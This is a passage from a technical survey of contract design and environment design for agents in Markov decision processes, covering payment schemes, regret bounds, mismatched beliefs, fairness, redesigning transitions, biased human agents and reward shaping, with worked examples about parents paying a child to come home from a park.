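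The algorithm for computing such a contract restricts promises to multiples of a small unit. Working from the last step to the first, it fills in a table of the most the principal can earn from each state with each promise. The STAR algorithm used a similar table to divide a budget, with the remaining money in place of the promise.

Because of the rounding, the result is only approximately incentive compatible. The agent may gain up to ε by ignoring the recommendations. Even a tiny gain may lead the agent to switch to an action that is much worse for the principal.

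Bollini and colleagues repair the contract by giving the agent a small share of the principal's reward. If p is the old payment for an outcome and r is the principal's reward for it, the new payment is

(1 − √ε)p + √ε r.

This adds √ε times the principal's old profit, r − p, to the agent's payoff. If the agent now departs from the recommended plan, it gains at most ε under the terms of the old contract. The departure can therefore lower the principal's old profit by at most √ε, because otherwise the agent would lose more from its share than it gained. Over H steps with rewards of at most 1 each, the principal also pays the agent a share of up to H√ε, so its total loss is at most (H + 1)√ε. The principal then changes its recommendations to match what the agent does.

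The repair can be wasteful in a small problem. Suppose a pass is worth 10 to the parents and they offer 2.475, which leaves the child 0.01 better off not studying. The formula raises the prize to about 3.23, although 2.5 would be enough. In a long process, raising one payment can change the agent's choices in earlier states, but this repair limits the total loss across all states at once.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time but may need a very fine grid of promises. With ten steps and payments of up to 2 per step, keeping the guaranteed loss below 0.1 requires an ε of about 0.00008, for which the grid formula gives about 97 million possible promises per state.

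### Observing progress along the way

An employer who cannot see an employee's effort may still receive a progress report. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (Zhang and Fang, 2026) studies how much such a report is worth. The agent takes a hidden action, reaches an intermediate state that the principal can see, and takes a second hidden action that leads to the final outcome. The principal earns a reward only at the end.

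In one example, a teacher earns 5 if a student finishes a programming project. Early effort costs the student 1.8 and leads to a good mid-term presentation with probability 0.9. After a good presentation, the student is certain to finish. Without early effort, the presentation always fails, and the student then finishes with probability 0.1 if they make no further effort.

If the teacher can pay only for final success, the best prize is about 2.22, which gives her a profit of 2.53. She can instead pay 2 for a good presentation and 0.1 for success, which raises her profit to 2.659. The presentation is better evidence of early effort than the final result, because an idle student can succeed by luck but never gives a good presentation. If the student breaks ties in her favour, the teacher can drop the payment for success and earn 2.75.

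A principal can also use the report to stop the project. In the second example, success is worth 10 to an employer. Early effort costs the worker 8 and almost always leads to a good report, after which success is certain. Without early effort, the report is always bad, but the worker can still succeed with probability 0.6 at a cost of 4.

The best contract without a stopping rule pays 8 for success. Under this contract, the worker skips the early effort and tries to catch up later, and the employer earns 1.2. If the employer instead offers 8.2 and stops the project after a bad report, the worker makes the early effort and the employer earns about 1.8. However, the employer again has to commit to its threat, because after a bad report it would earn nothing by stopping the project. If it let the project continue, the worker would still make the later effort for a prize of 8.2, and the employer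 would earn 1.08 on average.

Zhang and Fang separate what the report reveals about the agent's first action from what it reveals about the project's prospects. In the table, S is the number of intermediate states, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of first and second actions. Each factor is how many times larger the profit can be, up to a constant, than under the best contract that ignores the report.

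| What the report reveals | Paying midway | Stopping midway |
|---|---|---|
| nothing that the final outcome does not | no gain | no gain |
| the project's prospects only | no gain | up to S × N₂ |
| the first action and possibly the project's prospects | up to N₁ × N₂ | up to N₁ × N₂ |

Paying midway helps only when the report contains evidence about the agent's first action. Stopping can also let the principal abandon a bad project that the agent did nothing to cause. But stopping isn't always better, since a project with a disappointing report may still be profitable. Zhang and Fang construct a case in which paying midway earns the principal more.

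The large factors come from problems built to show the greatest possible advantage, in which costs grow exponentially from one action to the next. In the two simple examples, profit rose by about 5 per cent and 50 per cent.

### Principal and agent learning in turns

The methods so far require a table of states and full knowledge of the process. Ivanov and colleagues developed a method for larger problems, in which the principal and the agent take turns learning. Each solves an ordinary MDP, the agent with the principal's contracts fixed and the principal with the agent's responses fixed.

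On its turn, the agent learns how to respond to every contract the principal might offer in the current state, assuming that the principal will keep its present contracts in later states. The principal then chooses its best contracts against those responses. After one round, both make the right choices in the last step, because no later steps follow it. Each further round extends this back by one step, so in a process with T steps, the method reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. When the principal can see the agent's actions, a single round is enough. In a process that never ends, the method may not converge.

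For large problems, Ivanov and colleagues use deep Q-learning, which is Q-learning with neural networks. The agent's network estimates the value of each action without the current payment. Adding the expected payment under any contract then predicts which action the agent will choose, so the network doesn't need to learn about each contract separately. The principal's network estimates the value of having the agent take each action, and a linear program finds the cheapest contract that induces the best one.

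The principal can use the agent's Q values during training but not during testing, when it cannot see inside the agent. If its estimates of those values are slightly wrong, a payment meant to be just large enough may be too small. To guard against this, Ivanov and colleagues propose adding a small extra payment, which they call nudging. On random decision trees, the principal came within 1 to 2 per cent of the optimum without nudging, even though it recommended the best action in only about 90 per cent of states. The errors were probably in states that the agent rarely visited or that mattered little.

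They also tested the method on the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a seven-by-seven grid for 50 steps. A player gets a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour. Their total reward would be highest if each collected only its own colour, but selfish players take both. The principal wants to maximise this total while paying as little as possible. It looks for payments that make cooperation each player's best choice whatever the other does, as in k-implementation.

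The trained principal achieved the same total reward as fully cooperative players and paid out just over 30 per cent of it. New players that learned from scratch under its contracts followed its recommendations in 80 to 90 per cent of states and did almost as well. A simpler scheme, which paid out the same proportion of the total reward in every state, did much worse because it paid too much in some states and too little in others. On a smaller grid, the method needed a form of nudging to work well.

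The principal in the Coin Game sees the players' actions and pays according to them. The experiment therefore shows that the learning method can handle many more states than the hundred or so reached in earlier work on policy teaching, but not that it can do so when actions are hidden. Ivanov and colleagues also hope to coordinate AI agents with different owners, including language models that call tools and other agents. The players in their experiments are networks trained by Q-learning for a single game, so it is unclear how well the results would carry over to language models.

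### How quickly a principal can learn a good contract

Ivanov and colleagues measure how good the final contracts are but not how much the principal loses while learning them. *Contractual Reinforcement Learning* bounds this loss, measured as regret over T rounds.

| What the agent does | What the principal can pay for | Agent's costs | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes one decision per round | actions | unknown | √T |
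| makes one decision per round | outcomes | unknown | T^(2/3) |
| makes one decision per round | outcomes | known | √T |
| plans over several steps per round | outcomes | known | √T |

Learning is slower with hidden actions because the principal has to know how every action affects the outcome, including the bad ones. For example, parents cannot calculate the prize of 2.5 without knowing how often a child who doesn't study passes. The simplest way to find out is to induce every action many times. If the principal uses T^(2/3) rounds for this, its estimates are off by about T^(−1/3), and it loses about another T^(2/3) over the remaining rounds because of that error.

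A principal that knows the agent's costs can avoid most of these experiments. It varies the contract to find where the agent switches from one action to another. At each switching point, the difference in expected payments between the two actions equals the known difference in their costs, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities.

These bounds rely on several favourable assumptions. Most importantly, the principal sees the agent's action after making the payment. In the paper's example, a platform asks video creators how long they spent on a video, and they have no reason to lie because the contract has already fixed their payment. The agent also knows the process perfectly and does not try to influence later contracts, as if a new agent arrived in every round. For the T^(2/3) bound, the principal must start with, for each action, a contract that induces it, though this contract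 may be expensive.

For problems with several steps, the paper gives two methods. One has a regret bound that grows only with the square of the number of steps H, but it may take too long to compute. The other is computationally efficient, but its bound contains the factor λ^(1−H), where λ measures how well the outcomes distinguish between the agent's actions at each step. In the studying example, λ is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so with ten such steps the factor is about 3,800. The paper leaves open whether a single method could avoid both problems.

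Learning is much harder if the agent also has a hidden type. The paper cites Zhu and colleagues, who found that regret can then grow almost in proportion to T when there are many possible outcomes.

### When the agent expects different results

Incentive compatibility depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose the child thinks that studying raises the probability of passing from 0.4 to only 0.6. The parents must then promise 5 instead of 2.5, and since the child actually passes with probability 0.8, they pay 4 on average.

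The opposite mistake saves the parents money. A child who believes that studying guarantees a pass and that not studying guarantees a fail will study for a prize of 1. The parents then pay only 0.8 on average, which is less than the child's cost of studying. The contract is individually rational according to the child's beliefs, but the child would have been better off refusing it.

*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) extends the backward calculation to this case. The principal knows the true transition probabilities, while the agent plans with different ones. The linear programs minimise the payment under the true probabilities, but their constraints use the agent's.

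They compared shared and mismatched beliefs on small random problems with five states, three actions and three steps. With mismatched beliefs, the principal promised more but paid less on average, and achieved a higher value. The agent earned less than it expected. In these problems, the principal could gain from the mismatch by promising money for outcomes that the agent considered more likely than they were.

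To do this, the principal has to know what the agent believes. Yılmaz and colleagues start the principal with a list of possible models, all equally probable. In each episode, the principal draws a model at random according to the current probabilities, writes the best contracts for that model and observes what the agent does. It then raises the probability of the models that would have predicted those actions. The states that follow don't help it identify the agent's beliefs, because they depend on the true process instead.

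In experiments with 300 candidate models and 200 episodes, the principal's probabilities consistently converged on the agent's true model when each episode had three steps. With one step per episode, the agent rarely or never visited some states, and the principal sometimes failed to rule out wrong models. When the agent's true model was not among the candidates, the probabilities did not always converge on the closest one. Regret was lower when more candidates were close to the true model. Still, small errors in the estimated probabilities could lead to large losses, as one would expect when a slightly inadequate payment can change the agent's action.

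The principal in these experiments sees the agent's actions and knows their costs. Knowing the costs matters because a child who doesn't study may dislike studying or doubt that it helps. A child with correct beliefs and a cost of 2 would need the same prize of 5 as the pessimistic child with a cost of 1, so the parents could not tell them apart by varying the prize. Yılmaz and colleagues have no theoretical guarantees yet and leave hidden actions to future work.

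### One contract for agents of different skill

A principal may also have to offer the same contract to agents with different abilities. A skilled agent then earns more than a less skilled one for the same effort, and the less skilled agent may give up. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) studies whether a principal that cares about equality can prevent this.

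Their principal uses linear contracts, which give each agent a fixed share of the reward it produces. In the studying example, a prize of 2.5 for a pass worth 10 is a share of 25 per cent. The principal can change the share from step to step, but it must offer all agents the same share. Each agent's skill, which the principal never observes, multiplies its reward. Any agent can refuse the contract and avoid the cost of taking part.

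The principal maximises its own profit minus λ times the variance in wealth among all the parties, itself included. Changing the agents' share only redistributes wealth unless it also changes who takes part or how hard they work. The objective has to include profit because the principal could otherwise achieve perfect equality with an offer so low that everyone refuses and nobody earns anything. The principal also has to learn more slowly than the agents, or it may cut their share to zero before they learn to refuse bad offers.

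Tłuczek and colleagues tested the method on a version of the Coin Game with two agents of different skill. They compared it with a principal that maximises only its own profit, one that always gives the agents two thirds of the reward, and one that values both its own profit and the agents' total output. The equality score is 1 when everyone has the same wealth.

| Principal in the Coin Game | Total wealth | Equality | Wealth of the poorest party |
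|---|---|---|---|
| profit only | 3.4 | 0.200 | −0.2 |
| fixed share of two thirds | 45.5 | 0.947 | 11.2 |
| profit and total output (λ = 12) | 43.0 | 0.852 | 6.9 |
| profit and equality (λ = 1) | 45.5 | 0.992 | 14.7 |

The profit-seeking principal made little profit because there was almost no wealth left to share. The principal that aimed for equality produced as much total wealth as the fixed share did and distributed it more evenly.

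The results were less clear in Gather-Trade-Build, a more complex game in which agents collect resources, trade them and build houses. With λ = 0.1, the principal whose objective included equality raised total wealth from 180.7 under the fixed share to 306.4, and the wealth of the poorest party from 38.3 to 75.5. But the equality score was slightly lower, at 0.913 instead of 0.917. With λ = 1, equality rose to 0.922, while total wealth fell to 152.3. These figures are averages over five runs, and with λ = 0.1 the runs differed widely late in training.

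## Changing the environment instead of paying

Parents can also get their child home without paying anything. Suppose they persuade the park keeper to send the child out after the first visit. The child can no longer linger, so its best remaining behaviour is "Park, then Home".

With payments, this behaviour costs the parents 0.25 and leaves the child's value at 2, the same as before. Without the option to linger, the parents pay nothing and the child's value falls to 1.75, so the child loses the 0.25 that the parents would have paid.

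Non-negative payments can't make an agent worse off by its own reward, because it can keep its old policy. A planning agent also can't gain from having an option removed, because it could already have chosen not to use that option.

### The general framework

Zhang and colleagues treat payments and physical changes as cases of one problem, which has six parts.

| Part | What it describes | In the child's problem |
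|---|---|---|
| environment e | the surroundings in which the agent decides | the streets, the Park and Home |
| agent model | parameters θ for the agent's preferences and capabilities, and a function f that gives its best decisions in any environment | the child's rewards, and planning |
| change Δ | what the principal alters | ending the option to linger |
| admissibility condition | which changes the principal may make | the parents may restrict the Park but not move it |
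| environment transition function F | the new environment, e′ = F(e, Δ) | the Park without lingering |
| goal function G | the principal's value for the agent's decision and the change | the value of having the child home, minus any trouble with the keeper |

The function F describes the effect of the principal's change, whereas the transition function P of an MDP describes the effect of the agent's actions. The agent's problem doesn't have to be an MDP. In one of the paper's examples, a website's operator adds, removes or moves parts of the interface so that users stay longer and contribute more, but has to keep the main components and work within a template.

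The principal knows f, and if it doesn't know θ, it can learn by trying changes and watching the response, as it does with payments. When several decisions x are equally good for the agent, the principal again plans for the worst of them, and looks for the admissible change that achieves

max over Δ of min over x in f(θ, F(e, Δ)) of G(x, Δ).

The goal function can also include the agent's own value. Suppose it is free for the parents to end lingering or to close the Park. As before, they value the child's arrival Home at 4 and each period in the Park at −1.

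| Change | Behaviour | Value to the parents | Value to the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Park, then linger for ever | −1 | 2 |
| no lingering | Park, then Home | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Park closed | straight Home | 2 | 0.5 |

Parents who consider only their own value close the Park. If they give the child's value a weight between 1.2 and 6, they end lingering instead. Above 6, they leave the Park unchanged.

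### Shifting the costs in a linear program

Zhang and colleagues work out the framework in detail for an agent that solves a linear program. The agent chooses quantities x_j to minimise its total cost,

Σ (c_j + e_j) x_j,

subject to linear constraints and to a lower and an upper limit on each quantity. The internal cost c_j reflects the agent's preferences. The external cost e_j might be time, distance or money, and the principal can change it.

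For example, suppose a user of a computer network must send at least 10 units of traffic over links A and B, each of which can carry up to 8. Each unit costs the user 3 on A and 5 on B, so the user sends 8 units over A and 2 over B. The network operator wants the user to send 2 units over A and 8 over B.

Duality theory describes every set of costs for which the operator's plan is the cheapest. It gives each constraint a price, which is the extra cost to the agent of tightening that constraint by one unit. Here, π is the price of the requirement to send 10 units. If a quantity is between its limits, its cost must equal the price of what it contributes to the constraints. Its cost may be lower than that price if the quantity is at its upper limit, and higher if it is at its lower limit.

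The operator wants 2 units on A, which is between the limits, so A's cost must equal π. It wants 8 units on B, the upper limit, so B's cost can be at most π. The plan is therefore optimal exactly when A's cost is not negative and B costs no more than A. To meet these conditions, the operator has to close a gap of 2 between the two costs.

To rule out ties, Zhang and colleagues require the plan to remain optimal if any one cost rises or falls slightly. With a margin of 0.1, B's cost must be just over 0.1 below A's, so the operator has to shift the costs by about 2.1 in total. It can change one link's cost by the full amount, or change both by about 1.05 to keep the largest single change small.

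Lowering B's cost by 2.1 saves the user 16.8 on the 8 units it sends there, while raising A's cost by 2.1 adds 4.2 to the cost of the other 2 units. The admissibility condition can limit the total effect on the user and the change in each cost, and it can forbid any cost increase.

These conditions are all linear in the costs and prices because the operator has already fixed the quantities it wants. So the principal can find the best change in polynomial time if its objective is also linear.

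### Why transitions are harder to design than rewards

The linear program for payments relied on the IRL constraints,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^(-1) R ≥ 0.

When the principal paid the agent, the rewards were the only unknowns. When the principal changes the transitions instead, the unknowns appear both in the first bracket and inside the inverse matrix. Changing the transitions alters how often each policy visits each state, and the constraints are no longer linear.

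If the keeper sends a lingering child Home after each period with probability q, lingering is worth (2 + q)/(1 + q). Raising q from 0 to 0.5 lowers this value from 2 to 1.67, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers it only to 1.5.

More seriously, averaging two designs that work can produce one that fails. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1 or try to cross two bridges to a prize of 8, and the principal wants it to take the sure reward. Closing either bridge is enough. But if the principal averages these two solutions by leaving each bridge open half the time, independently, the agent gets across one time in four. The attempt then has an expected reward of 2, so the agent prefers it. When the principal changes rewards instead, averaging two solutions for the same target policy always gives another solution.

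Zhang and Parkes warned in 2008 that finding the environments that induce a given policy might be "quite expensive". The principal can easily test a single environment by solving the agent's MDP, but twenty optional changes can be combined into more than a million possible environments.

### Cultivating a behaviour

In *Cultivating Desired Behaviour*, Rabinovich, Dufton and colleagues (2010) change the transitions gradually while the agent is still learning. They compare this to a parent who fits safety wheels to a child's bicycle and raises them bit by bit. Promising sweets might make the child try harder but wouldn't make the bicycle easier to ride.

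Their agent uses policy iteration, which alternates between calculating the value of the current policy and improving the policy. The principal can alter the transitions before each iteration. The agent doesn't know about the principal and plans as if the current transitions are permanent.

The principal wants to minimise the difference between what happens now and what would happen if the agent followed the target policy in the original environment. Rabinovich and colleagues measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is Σ p log(p/q) for a distribution p and a reference distribution q. Each state and action contributes two terms, one for the change in the transitions and one for the agent's departure from the target policy, both weighted by how often the agent takes that action in that state.

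Suppose a move originally succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Reducing this probability to 0.5 has a cost of 0.22, and blocking the move has a cost of 1.61. If the agent rarely tries the move, even blocking it has a very low cost, much like a fine that the agent never incurs. Creating a previously impossible transition has an infinite cost, so the principal can make an existing transition less likely but can't add a new one.

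Rabinovich and colleagues tested the method on a four-by-four grid of hilly terrain, where moving uphill often fails and moving downhill can carry the agent too far. The agent found the shortest route to its goal, which was already the best route for it, in four iterations without help and in three with it. The principal also got the agent to avoid the centre of the grid, in four iterations, through changes that amounted to digging a hole there that would be hard to climb out of. The changes for this detour had a total cost of 7.17, compared with 2.15 for helping the agent find the shortest route sooner.

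Rabinovich and colleagues induced a policy on a two-by-two grid that payments on states cannot induce. An agent in the lower-left cell had to reach the goal in the lower-right cell by going through the two upper cells instead of moving directly to it. Payments on states would have to make each cell on this route worth more than the one before. The goal would then be worth more than the upper-left cell, so the agent would move directly to the goal. Payments for actions would avoid this problem, but they did not compare their method with such payments.

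The tests do not establish whether the behaviour would last once the terrain returns to normal. An agent that has learned its own best route faster has no reason to abandon it. But the detour was not the agent's best policy on the original terrain, so if the agent kept learning after the principal had filled in the hole, it would go back to the shorter route.

### Following the gradient

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Model Design for Markov Decision Process*, adjust rewards and transitions in small steps. Their agent is entropy-regularised, so its policy changes smoothly with the environment. To find the effect of a small change, the principal uses a recursion much like the one for Q values:

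change in Q(s, a) = change in R(s, a) + γ Σ [change in P(s, a, s′) × V(s′) + P(s, a, s′) × change in V(s′)].

The first term in the square brackets is zero when the principal changes only payments. It is large when the change redirects the agent from one state to another of very different value.

Chen and colleagues begin with an agent that acts quite randomly, which makes the problem smoother, and reduce the randomness as the design improves. After T updates, the gap between the result and the best possible one is at most roughly a constant times 1/√T. But as Thoma and colleagues point out, this guarantee assumes that the principal's objective is convex in the design, and the example with the two bridges violates that assumption.

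Both groups tested their methods on taxes. In the model Thoma and colleagues describe, a household's state is its wealth, and it chooses how much to work and consume. A value-added tax changes the reward from consumption, while an income tax changes the transitions because it slows the growth of wealth. The government has to anticipate how households with different tastes and productivity will respond to both taxes.

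Chen and colleagues' principal needs access to the agent's calculations. Thoma and colleagues' method, HPGD, needs only samples of the agent's behaviour, which is more realistic for a government, but its guaranteed convergence is slower. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the number of design updates by 16 for HPGD and by 4 for Chen and colleagues' method, although the two papers measure the error differently.

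### Redesigning for the agent's benefit

The principal and the agent may also want the same thing. The owner of a cleaning robot, for example, can move furniture out of its way or lay less slippery tiles. In *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments*, Keren, Pineda and colleagues (2017) look for the changes that most improve the agent's expected result within a design budget.

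One method adds the design decisions to the start of the agent's planning problem, so that an ordinary planner chooses the changes and the policy together. Another searches through sequences of changes, beginning with the most promising. It estimates how good each sequence could be by solving an easier version of the problem, such as one where actions have no harmful side effects. If these estimates are never too low, the search is certain to find the best design.

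Keren and colleagues tried the methods on small versions of five standard planning problems and on the cleaning robot.

| Problem | Examples of possible changes | Average fall in expected cost with one change |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle Tire | add spare tyres, make flat tyres less likely | 44% |
| Exploding Blocks World | make dropping a block less likely | 42% |
| Box World | relocate a truck, make wrong turns less likely | 28% |
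| Elevators | add a lift shaft, make falls less likely | 22% |
| Blocks World | make dropping a block less likely | 21% |
| cleaning robot | move furniture, add high-friction tiles | 15% |

These averages cover only the problems that the computer solved in time. With three changes, it solved none of the cleaning robot problems.

*Efficient Heuristic Search for Optimal Environment Redesign* (Keren, Pineda and colleagues, 2019) makes the search faster by reusing estimates. To estimate the benefit of removing one chair, the program calculates the benefit of clearing all the furniture from that part of the room. This never underestimates the benefit of removing the chair, and the program can reuse the result for every other piece of furniture there. On the cleaning robot problems with three changes that all the methods could solve, an exhaustive search took 230 seconds, the best earlier heuristic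 took 29 seconds, and the new one took 6 seconds.

The shortcut is safe if no change can harm the agent and the order of the changes doesn't matter. Both conditions hold when the designer only adds actions. They can fail when the principal and the agent want different things. For example, a second gate to the Park may reduce the parents' value even though it can't reduce the child's. In policy teaching, an estimate based on an easier version of the problem may also be too pessimistic, because an easier problem can lead the agent to adopt a policy that the principal likes less.

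*Redesigning Stochastic Environments for Maximized Utility* contrasts this shared-interest case with goal recognition design, where the agent and the designer have independent aims and the designer wants to find out as early as possible where the agent is going. Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017) explain in *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems* that the designer usually does this by blocking some actions. For instance, if the routes to the Park and to Home begin on the same street, closing that street to children bound for the Park would make the two routes split at School.

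*Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) extends the search for actions to remove so that it can optimise any measure the designer chooses. The search tries removing small sets of actions before larger ones, and the designer can stop it at any time and use the best designs found so far. *Learn to Change the World* (2025) gives a learning agent actions that change its own transitions. In the two-level version, the upper level chooses a configuration and the lower level learns the best policy for it.

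### When to redesign and when to pay

A redesign is attractive when the principal needs the same behaviour many times. The parents have to pay 0.25 for every walk that includes one visit to the Park. If changing the Park has a one-time cost of 20, it becomes cheaper than paying after 80 walks.

A principal who changes the environment may also need to know less about the agent. Parents who pay a child not to linger may have to make several offers to find out how much is enough. If they make lingering impossible instead, it doesn't matter how rewarding the child finds it, and they don't have to watch the child to decide whether to pay.

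But a redesign may affect people whose behaviour the principal has no reason to change. If the parents get the Park closed, every other child loses it too, whereas a payment can go to one child. An agent that is free to leave may do so if the redesign makes it worse off. For example, a website that removes a distracting feature may lose the users who came for it.

Physical changes can also have effects the principal did not foresee. Zhang and Parkes suggest that the principal may have to learn how its changes affect the environment while it is learning the agent's reward. A payment is usually easier to predict and withdraw.

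The parents can also combine a change to the environment with a payment. If they stop the child from lingering in the Park, the detour through the Park is worth 1.75 to the child instead of 2, so the payment needed for going straight Home from School falls from just over 1.5 to just over 1.25. But if they can pay only for arriving Home, they still have to offer just over 5, because a child offered that much would leave the Park after one visit anyway.

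## When the agent does not respond as the model assumes

A principal that learns the agent's reward from its responses can also use those responses to check its model of the agent. Every response rules out some rewards, and if no reward fits all the responses, at least one assumption about the agent is wrong. Suppose the child leaves the Park for a payment of 1 at Home one week and refuses 1.5 the next. The first response implies that lingering is worth at most 1 per period to the child, and the second implies that it is worth at least 1.25. No single reward satisfies both bounds, so the child either isn't planning optimally or doesn't have a stable reward.

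The parents can't tell from the contradiction what is wrong. The child may plan badly, have changed its mind or still be learning. Some failures produce no contradiction, because the agent behaves exactly like an optimal planner with a different reward.

### Short-sighted and present-biased agents

*Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* (Yu and Ho, 2022) adapts policy teaching to people who misjudge the future. Its model allows standard discounting and other ways of weighting future rewards.

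| Agent | Weight on a reward t steps away |
|---|---|
| standard | γ^t |
| short-sighted | γ^t up to τ steps ahead, 0 after that |
| present-biased | 1/(1 + kt) |

With k = 1, a present-biased agent prefers 11 dollars in 101 days to 10 dollars in 100 days, but prefers 10 dollars today to 11 dollars tomorrow. So on day 100 it abandons its plan to wait and takes the 10 dollars. To predict its behaviour, the principal has to distinguish what the agent expects to do later from what it will do.

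A short-sighted agent can need a very different payment from an optimal planner. If the child looks only one step ahead, then at School it compares 3 for going to the Park with 1 plus the payment for going Home. In the Park, it compares 1 for lingering with 1 plus the payment for going Home. Any payment between 0 and 2 produces "Park, then Home", whereas an optimal planner needs a payment between 1 and 5. Parents who choose 3, the safest payment for a planner, would send the short-sighted child straight Home. Yu and Ho prove that a principal who mistakes a short-sighted agent for an optimal planner may get an arbitrarily small fraction of what it could have achieved.

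Their principal can raise or lower rewards in advance, within a budget for the total size of the changes, or nudge the agent at the moment of choice by offering a bonus for a particular action. The agent doesn't anticipate nudges, so each one affects only the current decision.

Finding the best changes to the rewards is NP-hard. Yu and Ho therefore approximate the agent's choices with the random choice rule of an entropy-regularised agent, which lets the principal use a gradient method. The agent in their model always takes the action that looks best, so the randomness is only a computational device. The error this causes in the agent's values shrinks exponentially as the choices become less random.

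Nudges are easier to compute if the agent breaks ties in the principal's favour. The price of a nudge is then the cost of control, calculated from the agent's biased values. The principal can calculate all the prices first, then solve a linear program for how often to induce each action. Because the budget limits expected spending and the program may mix several actions in one state, the principal avoids the all-or-nothing choices that make the knapsack problem hard.

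### A test with 300 people

Yu and Ho recruited 300 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each worker played six navigation games on a ten-by-ten grid and earned a bonus that depended on the score. Workers could see the rewards only of squares within one, two or three steps, depending on the game. The researchers randomly assigned workers to play the original games, games with modified rewards, or games in which a message sometimes offered a bonus for moving in a certain direction.

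| Group | Average gain for the principal | Average cost | Moves matching the short-sighted model | Moves matching the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original games | – | – | 53.8% | 33.2% |
| modified rewards | 142.9 points | 73.7 points | 54.2% | 36.9% |
| nudges | 119.2 points | 50.3 points | 68.7% | 45.9% |

Both interventions gained the principal about 69 points after costs. The nudges cost less, but the principal has to pay for them again with each new agent, whereas one change to the environment may work for many agents. The short-sighted model predicted the workers' moves much better than the standard model, although it was wrong almost half the time in two of the groups. The incentives therefore helped the principal even though they were based on a crude model.

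The experiment is a limited test of human bias. The workers were short-sighted mainly because they lacked information, and the experiment did not test present bias. The principal and the workers also had the same reward function, so the incentives helped the workers find rewards they already wanted. In simulations, Yu and Ho found that the principal generally needed a larger budget when the agent's rewards differed from its own.

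### Telling a bias from a preference

A child who comes Home for a tiny payment may care little for lingering, or may enjoy lingering but look only one step ahead. The parents can find out which is true by postponing the payment by one period. A child who plans ahead still values the delayed payment at half its amount, while a short-sighted child ignores it.

Standard methods for inferring rewards don't make this distinction because they assume exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study how much an observer can learn about the preferences of agents that discount in other ways. A standard agent's behaviour already has many possible explanations, and an unknown bias adds more.

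Designers who change the environment instead of paying have the same difficulty. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) notes that earlier work on goal recognition usually assumed near-optimal agents. Those methods also had to evaluate many possible changes, which is impractical for a shopping website that is often redesigned. The paper uses machine learning to extend the approach to agents that do not plan optimally.

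### Bringing distant rewards closer

Sometimes the principal only wants to help the agent achieve its own long-term goals. It can then use potential-based reward shaping, the same shaping that makes rewards hard to identify from behaviour. With the sign of the state numbers Φ reversed, it adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′.

For example, suppose a student receives a reward of 10 after completing two assignments, each of which subtracts 3 for effort, with no discounting. Completing both gives a net reward of 4, but the first assignment alone gives a loss of 3, so a student who considers only the next step never starts.

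The principal can set Φ to the value of each state under the best plan. That value is 4 at the start, 7 after the first assignment, and 0 once the student has finished or given up. The first assignment now earns 7 − 4 = 3 points, which cancels the effort, while giving up at the start loses 4 points. The short-sighted student therefore begins, and by the same calculation prefers the second assignment to giving up halfway.

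Every route from start to end earns a total of −4 points, because the intermediate values cancel. A student who completes both assignments gets 3 and then −7, and one who gives up immediately gets −4. The points therefore make the best overall plan easier to find without changing which plan is best.

An experiment reported in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Rationality Enhancement Members Publications* tested this method on people. 186 players flew a plane between six cities, and finding the best route required them to look beyond short-term losses. Players who saw the original payoffs lost a median of 18.75 points per round, while those who saw payoffs that included the shaping points gained 5, measured by the original payoffs. A simpler scheme, which added 50 points for every flight towards the most profitable city, made a bad shortcut look better than the best route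 and brought no significant improvement.

The researchers also gave 111 people ten days to complete five writing assignments for a bonus of 20 dollars. When the to-do list showed a computed number of points or virtual dollars for each assignment, 85 per cent completed all five. Without these incentives, 56 per cent did. Giving every assignment the same number of points made no detectable difference. The computed incentives helped mainly by getting more people to start. With them, 87 per cent completed the first assignment, compared with 60 per cent in the control groups, and almost everyone who completed one assignment completed all five.

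In another experiment, the list contained one project worth 20 dollars and an equally demanding one worth 1 dollar. Without points, 33 per cent of people worked on the less valuable project. The share was 11 per cent with the computed points and 42 per cent with points based only on the length of each task. However, the computed points did not significantly increase the share of people who completed the valuable project.

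### Rewards as messages

People may also use rewards to communicate what they want. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two kinds of learner. One tries to collect as much reward as possible. The other treats each reward as evidence and uses Bayes' rule to infer which policy the teacher probably has in mind.

The difference matters when a teacher rewards progress. Suppose an owner gives a dog a biscuit for every step it takes along the path to the house. A dog that understands the biscuits as messages follows the path and goes in, but one that only wants biscuits can keep stepping back and then forward again to earn more. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle.

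In three sets of experiments, people gave feedback to virtual dogs. Some judged individual actions, some trained a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve, and some taught learning algorithms that treated feedback either as a reward or as a message. Participants strongly tended to use rewards as messages, even when this created cycles that a reward-maximising learner could exploit.

The participants gave rewards as teachers, so the experiments don't show how people respond to receiving them. They suggest that a human principal who sets incentives by intuition may reward the wrong behaviour. The problem is easy to recognise if the agent keeps undoing and repeating a rewarded step. The principal can reward only reaching the goal, or penalise backward steps enough to cancel the gain. Potential-based rewards avoid the problem because, without discounting, they add up to zero around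 any loop.

The assumption that payments simply add to the agent's reward would also fail if the agent took a payment as a sign of what the principal thinks. A child might leave the Park for a smaller payment than the linear program recommends because the child infers from the offer that the parents disapprove of lingering. The parents would then underestimate how much the child enjoys the Park.

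### An agent that holds out for a better offer

An agent can also exploit elicitation by refusing good offers on purpose. In the earlier example, the child's true reward for lingering was 1.2 per period, and the parents' second offer, 1.575 at Home, was enough. If the child refuses, the parents raise the offer to about 1.84 and then to about 1.97.

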